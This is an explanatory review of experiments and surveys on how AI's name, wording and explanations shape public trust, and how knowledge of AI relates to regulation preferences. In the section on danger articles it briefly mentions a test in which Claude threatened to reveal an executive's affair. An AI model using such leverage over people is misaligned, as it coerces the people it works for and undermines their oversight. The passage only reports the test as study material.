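Some people carry opinions from one AI system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and others in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. In another experiment, by Manoli and others, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of all AI, and they generalised more about AI than about humans. These results make it more plausible that a disappointing self-driving car leads people to expect slower progress in chatbots, but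 the experiments measured trust and willingness to use AI and did not test this.

### Errors in both directions

Mistakes about how AI works can make its risks look smaller or larger. The slogan that LLMs only predict words makes them seem harmless, while the claim that AI must maximise reward can make every system trained by reinforcement learning look as if it will try to seize control of its own score. Both rest on the same faulty inference from what a system was scored on in training to what it will do afterwards.

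The same mistake can lead a person to underestimate one risk and overestimate another. Someone who thinks of an LLM as autocomplete may dismiss the idea that it could hack a company and also exaggerate the danger of letting a doctor consult it. Correcting the mistake would then increase one worry and reduce the other. This makes it difficult to predict from a person's misconceptions alone whether they worry too much or too little about AI.

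Many arguments about risk don't depend on a theory of how AI works. If criminals can use a chatbot to write convincing scam messages in 20 languages, their victims lose the same amount whether the program predicts words or follows rules. To judge that risk, people need to know what the chatbot can do, how much it costs and who can get it. Similarly, a translator who fears for her job needs to know whether clients will accept the machine's work at its price, which she can find out from clients.

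How people organise their work with a model can matter more to an employer than the model's internal workings. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did no better at diagnosis, within the margin of error, than doctors using conventional resources. But GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial on the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then compared the two assessments. Doctors working this way were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

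Understanding how an AI system works is important when people choose a remedy for the harm it causes. A filter in a company's app may stop some fraudsters, but it won't stop those who download an LLM's weights and run the model on their own computers. Deciding who should pay for the harm may require less technical knowledge. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable without having to determine how the chatbot produced its answer.

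## Experiments that change the name, the wording or the explanation

Some critics blame public misunderstanding of AI on the words people use for it. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced that she would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because she thought they might make the public overestimate the technology. If she is right, journalists and companies might help people reason better about AI by choosing their words more carefully.

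Survey experiments have tested whether people's views of an AI system change with its name, the wording of a description, or the explanation of what the system is. Researchers randomly give people different versions of a text and compare their answers afterwards. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the text. A new name has sometimes changed how much people trust a system, human-like wording has made little difference, and explanations have changed some beliefs but not others.

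### Ten names for one system

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments, mostly with British participants, to find out how much a system's name matters. They chose ten terms that researchers use for software that makes or supports decisions. In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of these terms, with no other information about the system. They rated statements about it, such as that it "has intentions", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings, with the most familiar terms first.

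| Term | Familiar | Easy to picture | Complex | Controllable | Human-like | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.34 | 4.19 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Technical system | 3.54 | 2.50 | 3.60 | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.88 |
| Automated system | 3.46 | 2.65 | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Algorithm | 3.26 | 2.41 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
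| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 2.89 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Machine learning | 2.79 | 2.15 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
| Decision support system | 2.55 | 2.05 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
| Robot | 2.54 | 3.46 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 2.43 | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 |

Only about 40 people rated each term, so differences smaller than about 0.3 points could easily be chance. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity, 18% in capability, 14% each in controllability and human-likeness, and 11% in complexity. The effect on familiarity is expected, since people use computers more often than statistical models. "Artificial intelligence" scored highest for human-likeness, but its score was still on the "disagree" side of the scale. People thought robots were more controllable than AI.

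The same people then compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The term made no detectable difference here: the estimates for the ten terms lay within 0.2 points of each other on a five-point scale, while those for the 13 tasks spanned 1.8 points. People rated AI as more capable in general than a statistical model, but they didn't expect it to be better at reading an X-ray. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to interpret every term as simply "not a human". A specific task may also give people a better basis for judgment than a name does.

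In the second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences about an employee named Chris. In one version, a system at a factory assigns Chris a machine part to check, using records of past breakdowns. In the other, a system at a call centre evaluates his performance from the content and tone of his calls. The text either used one of six terms for the system or said that a manager made the decision. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the decision and how fair it was to Chris.

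| Decision-maker | Trust, evaluating Chris | Trust, assigning work | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
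| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.2 points more than "artificial intelligence", a difference of nearly one standard deviation. They trusted an "algorithm" or a "robot" almost 0.6 points more than AI. When the system assigned work, they trusted the statistical model least. Langer and colleagues describe the advantage of some terms over AI as an overall effect, but their figures for it apply only to evaluating Chris. None of the six names was the most trusted in both tasks, and the task affected trust more than the name did. People trusted "artificial intelligence" about 2.5 points more when it assigned work than when it evaluated Chris.

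The word "sophisticated" may have helped the statistical model, since no other term included praise. But people in the first experiment rated this term lowest for capability, so trust in it probably didn't come from a belief that it was powerful. People may have trusted it because they expected a statistical model to stick to the data.

Langer and colleagues treat the terms as names for the same system, but a robot and a statistical model are different. Someone who would accept one but not the other as a judge of phone calls may be drawing a sensible conclusion from the little information available. The experiment therefore shows that names affect trust, but not that they mislead people.

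The researchers also warn that a study's conclusion can depend on its terminology. An earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, from which they took the stories about Chris, found no significant difference between trust in an algorithm and trust in a manager when either assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result for "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted the system significantly less than the manager when it was called by any of the other four terms, including Lee's own term, "algorithm". Differences in terminology therefore can't fully explain why the results differed.

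### "AI" or "robots" in a question about policy

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether people agreed that a technology needed careful management, and randomly called the technology "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the average was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots".

If the name had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time (p = 0.146). This null result is informative because the survey was large enough to estimate the differences precisely. The gap between "AI" and "robots" had a standard error of 0.05 points, so the true gap is probably no more than 0.2 points.

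This result is compatible with those of Langer and colleagues. A person can think that robots are easier to control than AI and still want careful management of both. The question was also easy to agree with, and 82% of Americans did. A proposal that divided people more evenly might reveal an effect of the name.

Opinions did differ when the survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a technology much more capable than today's AI. Support for developing it was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI.

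### Describing products as if they were people

Another common complaint concerns anthropomorphic wording, such as the claim that a program "knows" or "decides" something. Critics fear that such language makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 16 invented products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers. They wrote two descriptions of each product, both under 80 words, one human-like and one neutral. The human-like descriptions used four kinds of language:

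- thinking, as in "believe" or "decide"
- independent action, as in "monitor" or "choose"
- biology, as in "neurons" or "synapses"
- conversation, as in "ask" or "tell"

For each pair of products, participants read a human-like description of one and a neutral description of the other. Depending on the question, they then chose the product they would trust for their own use or the one they thought would give better results for its users in general. The researchers randomly decided which product got the human-like description, so if the wording made no difference, people would choose that product about half the time.

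Across 954 people, Inie and colleagues found no overall advantage for human-like descriptions. In the first of their two studies, however, people slightly preferred the human-like version when it described recommendation systems and personal assistants in the language of thinking, choosing it for their own use about 57% of the time. In the second study, the researchers moved each kind of language to different products to separate the effect of the language from that of the product. They concluded that the combination of product and language mattered more than human-like language in general.

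Participants' comments suggest why. Many, whichever description they had read, said they had chosen the lesser of two evils, or the product that would do less harm if it failed. They had to pick one product from each pair, so a choice doesn't show that they trusted either.

Some philosophers argue that "trust" suits only beings capable of goodwill, and that people should call machines "reliable" instead. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then judged three situations involving AI that assists drivers. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much they blamed the AI (3.50 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), how far they held it accountable, or how confident they would feel using it.

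Participants also rated eight general statements about AI in cars, and the two groups differed on two of them. Those who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more strongly that the AI would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048) and that it cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003). The result for ease of use is weak, because eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time by chance. The result for well-being is stronger, but this group had just read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms" and may have been repeating it.

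Names like Autopilot seem to have more influence than words like "trustworthy" and "reliable" on what drivers think is safe, perhaps because such names suggest what the car can do. The two adjectives only describe the system as good.

### Human-like and neutral articles about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also tested wording, using whole articles about real technologies. Americans without a background in computer science read three articles, seven or eight pages in total, about either LLMs or systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited each article into a human-like version and a neutral one. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral one referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

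Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. After removing people who failed a reading test, Hou and colleagues had 815 participants, including 97 who read articles about the dangers of AI instead.

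#### Measuring evidence for no effect

When an ordinary significance test finds nothing, the reason may be that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

To calculate the bottom half, they had to assume how large an effect might be. They used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ (tau) of one-eighth of the scale's width. For the question about society, which had answers from 0 to 4, τ was 0.5 points.

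For that question, the articles on LLMs and recommendation systems together gave a Bayes factor of 8.21. The results were about eight times as probable if human-like wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the assumed size. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of 8.21/(8.21 + 1), or 89%.

A Bayes factor depends on the assumed size of the effect. Among people who read about LLMs, opinions of AI's impact on society became 0.13 points more positive with either version, so the difference between the versions was almost exactly zero. In that case, the Bayes factor is approximately

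BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²)

where s is the standard error of the difference. Hou and colleagues' value of 6.64 implies that s was about 0.076 points. They also tried other assumptions, and the Bayes factor fell to 3.43 with τ at 0.25 and rose to 9.90 with τ at 0.75. A hypothesis that predicts large effects does worse when the observed effect is tiny.

Based on the standard error, the true difference between the two versions is probably less than 0.15 points in either direction on a scale four points wide. Human-like wording could still have a small immediate effect on this opinion, but not a large one.

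Hou and colleagues counted a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence. By that standard, 12 of the 13 combined results favoured no effect. The exception, on whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, was inconclusive (1.78). When they analysed the technologies separately, they found moderate evidence for no effect on seven of the 13 measures for LLMs and on ten for recommendation systems. The rest were inconclusive.

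#### What the subject of an article can change

Reading the articles about danger changed people's answers. These articles covered catastrophic risks, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Afterwards, readers' opinions of AI's impact on society were 0.40 points lower (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower (with a Bayes factor of 37).

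The scores for safety testing before and after reading should be compared with caution, because the questions were different. Participants first judged, for instance, whether testing can eliminate flaws, and later whether it can prevent false statements. But the change of questions can't explain the fall in confidence, because the other four groups answered the same two sets and their confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points. The articles about danger reduced confidence by about half a point relative to those groups.

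The same comparison helps interpret the answers about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues found the effect of the articles about danger inconclusive, because readers agreed with these statements slightly less afterwards than before. However, the statements shown after reading made bolder claims, such as that people may become unable to turn advanced AI off, and agreement fell in every group. The drop was 0.14 points among readers of the articles about danger, about 0.35 among people who read about LLMs, and about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Relative to the other groups, people who read about danger ended up more worried.

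People who had read about LLMs also worried more about losing control of AI than people who had read about recommendation systems, by about 0.37 points. Changing the wording changed this worry by only 0.12 points for LLMs and 0.06 for recommendation systems, and either difference could be due to chance. Hou and colleagues didn't test the gap between the technologies directly, but the uncertainty in their other comparisons suggests it is much too large to be due to chance.

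One explanation is that people were still picturing the technology they had just read about when they answered questions about "AI" in general. But the articles about LLMs reported that nobody fully understands these models, and one of the statements people later rated was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. Readers could have agreed more with that statement because they had just learned a relevant fact, without picturing a different kind of system.

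Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, and used an LLM to count the phrases that described the chatbot in human-like terms. Reading articles that described LLMs in human-like terms did not lead people to use more such phrases than reading neutral versions did (BF₀₁ = 18). People who read about danger used more of them afterwards. The researchers call this strong evidence, but their Bayes factor of 2.7 is below their own threshold for even moderate evidence.

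### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* tested the effect of different explanations, which articles that differ only in wording cannot show. It used three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The last presented them as companions with intentions of their own. These versions were inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings, by its purpose, and by its beliefs and desires. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and the same short lesson on how LLMs learn from data.

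In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of the videos or no video. Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, ranging from doing computations to feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups. The increase came from cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones such as having intentions (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired stayed close to 1. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had drawn conclusions that went beyond its content.

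The machine video did not detectably lower the ratings compared with no video. Ratings for emotional capacities were already so low that they had little room to fall. Ratings for cognitive capacities had more room, but learning how an LLM generates text apparently didn't persuade people that it can't reason or know things. The explanation may still have worked, because someone can understand next-token prediction and still think an LLM reasons well.

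People who watched a video were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47). Since the companion video and the others led to different ratings, this extra confidence can't be a sign of accuracy. A bad explanation of AI may leave an audience as confident as a good one.

Viewers of the tool video trusted LLM output more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31), with the other two groups in between. Critics of human-like language usually fear the opposite, that treating AI as a person will make people trust it too much. People who watched the machine video also had warmer feelings about LLMs than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48), so a mechanical explanation doesn't necessarily turn people against AI.

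### Relying on answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants. The companion video had much the same effect on ratings as before, although ratings of cognitive capacities were lower overall than in 2024. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

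The videos had no detectable effect on how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was about 75% of the time in every group. But people who had watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. They agreed with 87% of the consistent replies and 57% of the contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that a mechanical explanation can change what people do as well as what they believe. But people can notice a contradiction without finding the right answer. Each question had only two possible answers, and half of the contradictory replies gave the correct one, so a person who rejected such a reply would often be wrong. Participants also couldn't reliably tell true replies from false ones, and they agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

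Using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. Viewers who had already answered the questions gave LLMs lower cognitive ratings than viewers who had not (5.41 versus 5.83). The lower ratings are reasonable, since four of Theta's eight replies made no sense, but a more reliable chatbot might have strengthened the video's message.

### Showing that the answers vary

People can also learn about an LLM by seeing what it does. Chatbots normally show one reply at a time, which hides the randomness in how the software draws tokens. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested the effect of showing people several replies to the same question. Each of their 19 participants, almost all graduate students, saw a single reply from GPT-4, a set of ten, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted. The order varied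 between participants.

The number of replies had no significant overall effect on trust, on how human-like the model seemed, or on how hard people found the task. With 19 people, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. Many participants studied computer science and may have already known that the replies vary.

Interview participants interpreted the same evidence differently. One saw ten conflicting answers to a riddle and concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that varied replies made it seem more human, because a person asked the same question ten times would also word the answer differently each time. A third took the variety as a sign of wide knowledge.

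Participants who saw the model repeatedly give the same main answer often trusted it more. One suggested that it might be drawing on "a reliable source or database". The researchers had hoped to show that an LLM works with probabilities, but this participant suggested the same explanation that many respondents in the Searchlight poll chose, that the model looks up its answers.

Even when most of a model's replies agree, they can be wrong. In one riddle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten replies, GPT-4 began eight by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest.

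### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because participants knew different amounts about the system. In Langer and colleagues' first experiment, participants had only a name, so any difference in their ratings had to come from it. Hou and colleagues' participants had several pages of facts, which gave them much more to base their opinions on than the choice between "thinks" and "processes". Langer and colleagues expected the effect of a name to shrink if people also learned, for example, that the system was right 95% of the time.

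Yet Inie and colleagues used very short descriptions of invented products, and human-like language still made no overall difference to trust. The kind of change may therefore matter more than the length of the text. When Langer and colleagues replaced "artificial intelligence" with "statistical model", readers could reasonably imagine another kind of system, whereas Inie and colleagues changed how they described a product but not what it did.

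Familiarity is another possible reason. People have no experience of an invented call-centre system, while 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Someone who has seen a chatbot make mistakes has better evidence of its abilities than a journalist's choice of verb. But a new description can still change beliefs about a familiar system, as the companion video did for LLMs in both 2024 and 2025. That video also presented LLMs as having intentions, which goes further than using human-like words.

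The experiments also measured different things. Langer and colleagues measured trust in one decision about one employee, while Hou and colleagues asked whether AI is good for society. People's answers to the broader question also depend on their jobs, their politics and what they have heard about AI over several years, so one article is less likely to change them. Most of the effects that did appear closely matched the content people were shown. Guidelines that mentioned caring led people to think that AI cares, and a video about intentions led them to attribute intentions to AI. The articles about danger changed a broad opinion, but they argued directly for a conclusion about AI's effect on society.

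Sample size may account for some of the remaining difference. Langer and colleagues had about 44 people for each combination of name and task in their second experiment. Groups that small give a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Hou and colleagues had about 360 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them, so the true effect of calling a system AI rather than a statistical model could be well below the observed 1.2 points.

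All of these experiments measured people's reactions within a single session. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might add up when people meet the same language every day. The effects might also fade within hours, or cancel out when one article calls AI a tool and the next calls it a colleague. The benefit of Kulesza and colleagues' 15-minute lesson lasted for days, but nobody has shown that the effect of a five-minute video or a change of wording lasts that long.

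## Whether better understanding changes policy preferences

Someone can learn how a chatbot works and still want the same laws as before, because policy preferences also depend on how much risk people will accept, whom they trust to write the rules, and what they think the rules would cost.

The claim that understanding changes policy preferences can mean that people who know more about AI tend to want different policies, that information about AI's dangers changes which policies people want, or that correcting a mistaken mental model does so. Large surveys have found a small and inconsistent link between knowledge of AI and policy preferences. Experiments show that information about AI's dangers makes AI seem riskier to people, but there is less evidence that it changes their policy preferences. There does not seem to be a published experiment that taught people the differences between kinds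 of AI and then asked which policies they wanted.

### What more knowledgeable people want

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Asked whether AI requires regulation, respondents gave an average answer of 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with high AI knowledge scored 0.26 points (about 0.16 standard deviations) higher than the rest, after adjustment for country, age, education, perceived risk and other differences.

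"High knowledge" meant answering three multiple-choice questions correctly, which about 23% of people did. They had to recognise that unlocking a phone with your face uses AI and an electric pencil sharpener does not, that Anthropic develops AI, and that people fear deepfakes. None of the questions covered how any system works, so someone could answer all three correctly and still think programmers write a chatbot's replies.

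Careless answers may also explain part of the link. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and people who rush are more likely to miss an easy question and to pick answers at random. Random answers average 4 on this scale, so careless people would appear to know less and to want less regulation. The analysis did not adjust for attention. News exposure may contribute too, because people who have heard of Anthropic probably also follow the news, where they hear arguments for regulation.

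Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between invented proposals with randomly varied features. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. This figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

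| Preference, in percentage points | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12.1 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Government over technology firms | 0.6 (not detectable) | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| International over national rules | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The preference for safety was nearly the same in all three areas, although people read descriptions of very different machines. The workplace description mentioned call centres and warehouses, while the warfare description mentioned attack drones and missile systems. People may want safety whatever machine they picture, or they may have been responding to the wording, since every safety proposal promised to protect people "against AI harms", which is attractive in any setting. Opinions on who should make the rules did vary with the setting, so respondents were not simply ignoring it.

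Across the whole sample, the preference for safety was similar among people with high and low knowledge. It varied much more between countries, from 22 points in the United Kingdom and 17 in the United States to 3 in India and 1 in China. The more knowledgeable group preferred government over company rules more strongly, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons.

### Perceived risk matters more than education

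Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, asked 1,099 American adults in mid-2023 about stronger measures. They asked one set of questions about slowing AI development and another about banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines.

Education had no detectable effect on support for slowing AI or for the bans, but perceived risk strongly predicted both. When perceived risk was one standard deviation higher, support was 0.49 standard deviations higher for slowing AI and 0.59 higher for the bans. The relationship held after adjustment for trust in government, companies and AI itself. But respondents answered all the questions at the same time, so the results don't establish that perceived risk led to support for a ban. Someone who already wanted a ban might have rated the risks higher to match.

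Lundgren and Tallberg found a much weaker link between perceived risk and support for regulation, a correlation of 0.11 compared with about 0.6 in the American study. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. An optimist about AI can easily agree that it "requires regulation", but is less likely to want a ban on large data centres. If better understanding changes preferences, the effect is more likely to appear in questions about costly or divisive policies.

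Bullock and colleagues also asked how far people trusted chatbots, LLMs, robots and game-playing AI. The average scores ranged from 3.7 to 4.2 out of 7, and the consistency of the answers implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between trust in any two of the technologies. People who trusted chatbots therefore tended to trust game-playing programs too. Many people may have one attitude to everything called AI, or they may have given similar answers because the four questions were similar. A person can also trust two machines while knowing that they work differently.

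Other questions mixed the kinds of system together. For example, people rated whether "robots/AIs" might harm them without saying which they had in mind. Bullock and colleagues regard the variety of terms as a strength because it covers many technologies, but this variety also makes the survey unsuitable for finding out whether someone who fears robots wants different rules for chatbots.

### Feeling informed about AI

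Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which answers help to predict which others and attaches probabilities to the links. For each answer X, they calculated how much of the variation in support for legal requirements, Y, it could account for:

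S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much average support differs between people who gave different answers to X. If support were 90% whether people felt well or badly informed, S would be zero.

Cremaschi and colleagues report 0.5% each for how well informed people felt and how interested they were in AI, and 32.9% for whether they thought the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough. The last figure seems too high. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who found the EU rules too lax, 92% among those who found them appropriate, 73% among those who found them too strict, and 88% among those who didn't know. Putting these percentages and the group sizes into the formula gives about 4.5%. Recalculating the figures for political orientation and media exposure shrinks them by a similar factor, so the order of importance probably stands.

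An opinion about whether rules are strict enough is close to a policy preference, so it is unsurprising that it predicts another one. How informed people feel is also a poor measure of how much they know. Since 90% of the Germans surveyed wanted legal requirements, no characteristic could sharply separate supporters from opponents.

People who feared losing control of AI were more likely to want stricter rules. In the network, 48% of those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable thought the EU's rules were too lax, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

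### Knowing less and using AI more

Most of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are more eager to use it. The researchers also asked four groups to predict the relationship, and between 64% and 74% of each expected people who know more to be more eager.

Tully and colleagues used proper tests, which the surveys of policy preferences did not. One had 25 questions and another had 17, covering technical concepts, good practice and where AI is used. In a study of 234 American undergraduates, each additional correct answer went with a drop of 0.05 points in willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments, on a scale from 1 to 5, or about half a point for ten more correct answers.

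Tully and colleagues propose that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. A later experiment with 1,006 people fits this explanation. People who knew less about AI were more interested in using it for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, but less interested in using it for tasks that seem to need only qualities machines share, such as logic.

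In another of the studies, people with lower scores were more interested in AI products but also more afraid of AI's impact on humanity, so knowing less does not necessarily mean wanting fewer restrictions. Fear might lead them to support a ban, while regular use might lead them to oppose one. Bullock and colleagues found that people exposed to AI more often were less supportive of slowing it down, but not less supportive of bans. Tully and colleagues did not ask about policy, so their results cannot show whether fear or regular use has the stronger influence.

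Knowledge may also affect support for only some uses of AI. Horowitz and colleagues linked it to lower support for autonomous weapons but not for self-driving cars. A single question about regulating "AI" would not capture this difference.

### Information about danger

Experiments on risk information give people a message about what AI might do and then measure what changes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Apart from a control group that saw no headlines, participants saw five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about human extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

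The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether such stories distract people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence of this. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

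The first experiment also included questions about a petition for responsible AI development, and the second about support for AI policies, but the article's main text gives no results for either. A change in perceived risk need not produce an equally large change in policy preferences. If a message raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, and the link Bullock and colleagues found were entirely causal, support for slowing AI would rise by about 0.1 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.49). A study needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half as large, so it could easily detect the change in perceived risk but miss the change in policy support.

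Some research does report a change in policy support. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Cremaschi and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier work that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as discrimination by automated decisions.

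Knowledge seems to have had the opposite effect on an audience at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and discussion about AI and human extinction. Their median estimate of the risk, if developers of advanced AI proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, with a larger rise among people less familiar with the subject. This need not conflict with Heinrich and Witko's result. People new to a subject have more to learn about the risk, while people who know the technology may find it easier to see what a law could do about it.

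After the Harvard event, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. This is closer to a policy preference than a probability estimate is, but it leaves open what governments should do. The audience had also chosen to attend, and without a control group the survey can't show whether people were responding to the talk's content or wanted to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

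Campaigners have also begun to compare messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from a test with 1,063 people that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public more than warnings about extinction. They work for campaign and policy organisations, for which raising concern is a goal in itself. But the message that raises the most concern may not be the one that gives people the most accurate idea of AI or most changes the laws they want.

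### Correcting the picture of the machine

It is hard in practice to correct people's beliefs about AI without also warning them. Telling people that an LLM's weights contain no rules for developers to edit corrects the belief that programmers wrote its answers, but it is also alarming. If support for regulation then rises, people may have reasoned better about how to control the system, or they may simply have become more afraid.

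Asking about several policies would help to distinguish better understanding from greater general concern. Suppose 60% of people support requiring filters in chatbot apps, and 60% support requiring companies to protect model weights from theft. A general warning might raise both to 66%. A lesson explaining that a thief could run the weights without the app's filters might raise support for protecting the weights to 70% and leave support for filters unchanged, or even reduce it. A shift in support from one remedy to another would be better evidence of a corrected mental model than a rise in support for both.

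The experiments closest to this design each omit part of it. Neither Hou and colleagues nor the study of machine, tool and companion videos measured support for particular laws. Zhang and Dafoe asked about policy but did not teach respondents anything.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to an LLM that tried to change their attitudes or beliefs on some topic, and a randomly chosen group saw a general warning first. In the second study, another group also learned what their LLM was trying to achieve. The warning helped protect people against persuasion, so a brief lesson about AI can affect political opinions. But the researchers measured opinions on the conversation topic and trust in AI, not preferences about AI law.

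### Deliberative polls as a substitute

Deliberative polls give people much more time to learn. The organisers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss it in small groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey. Citizens' panels are similar but usually end with joint recommendations instead of a second survey.

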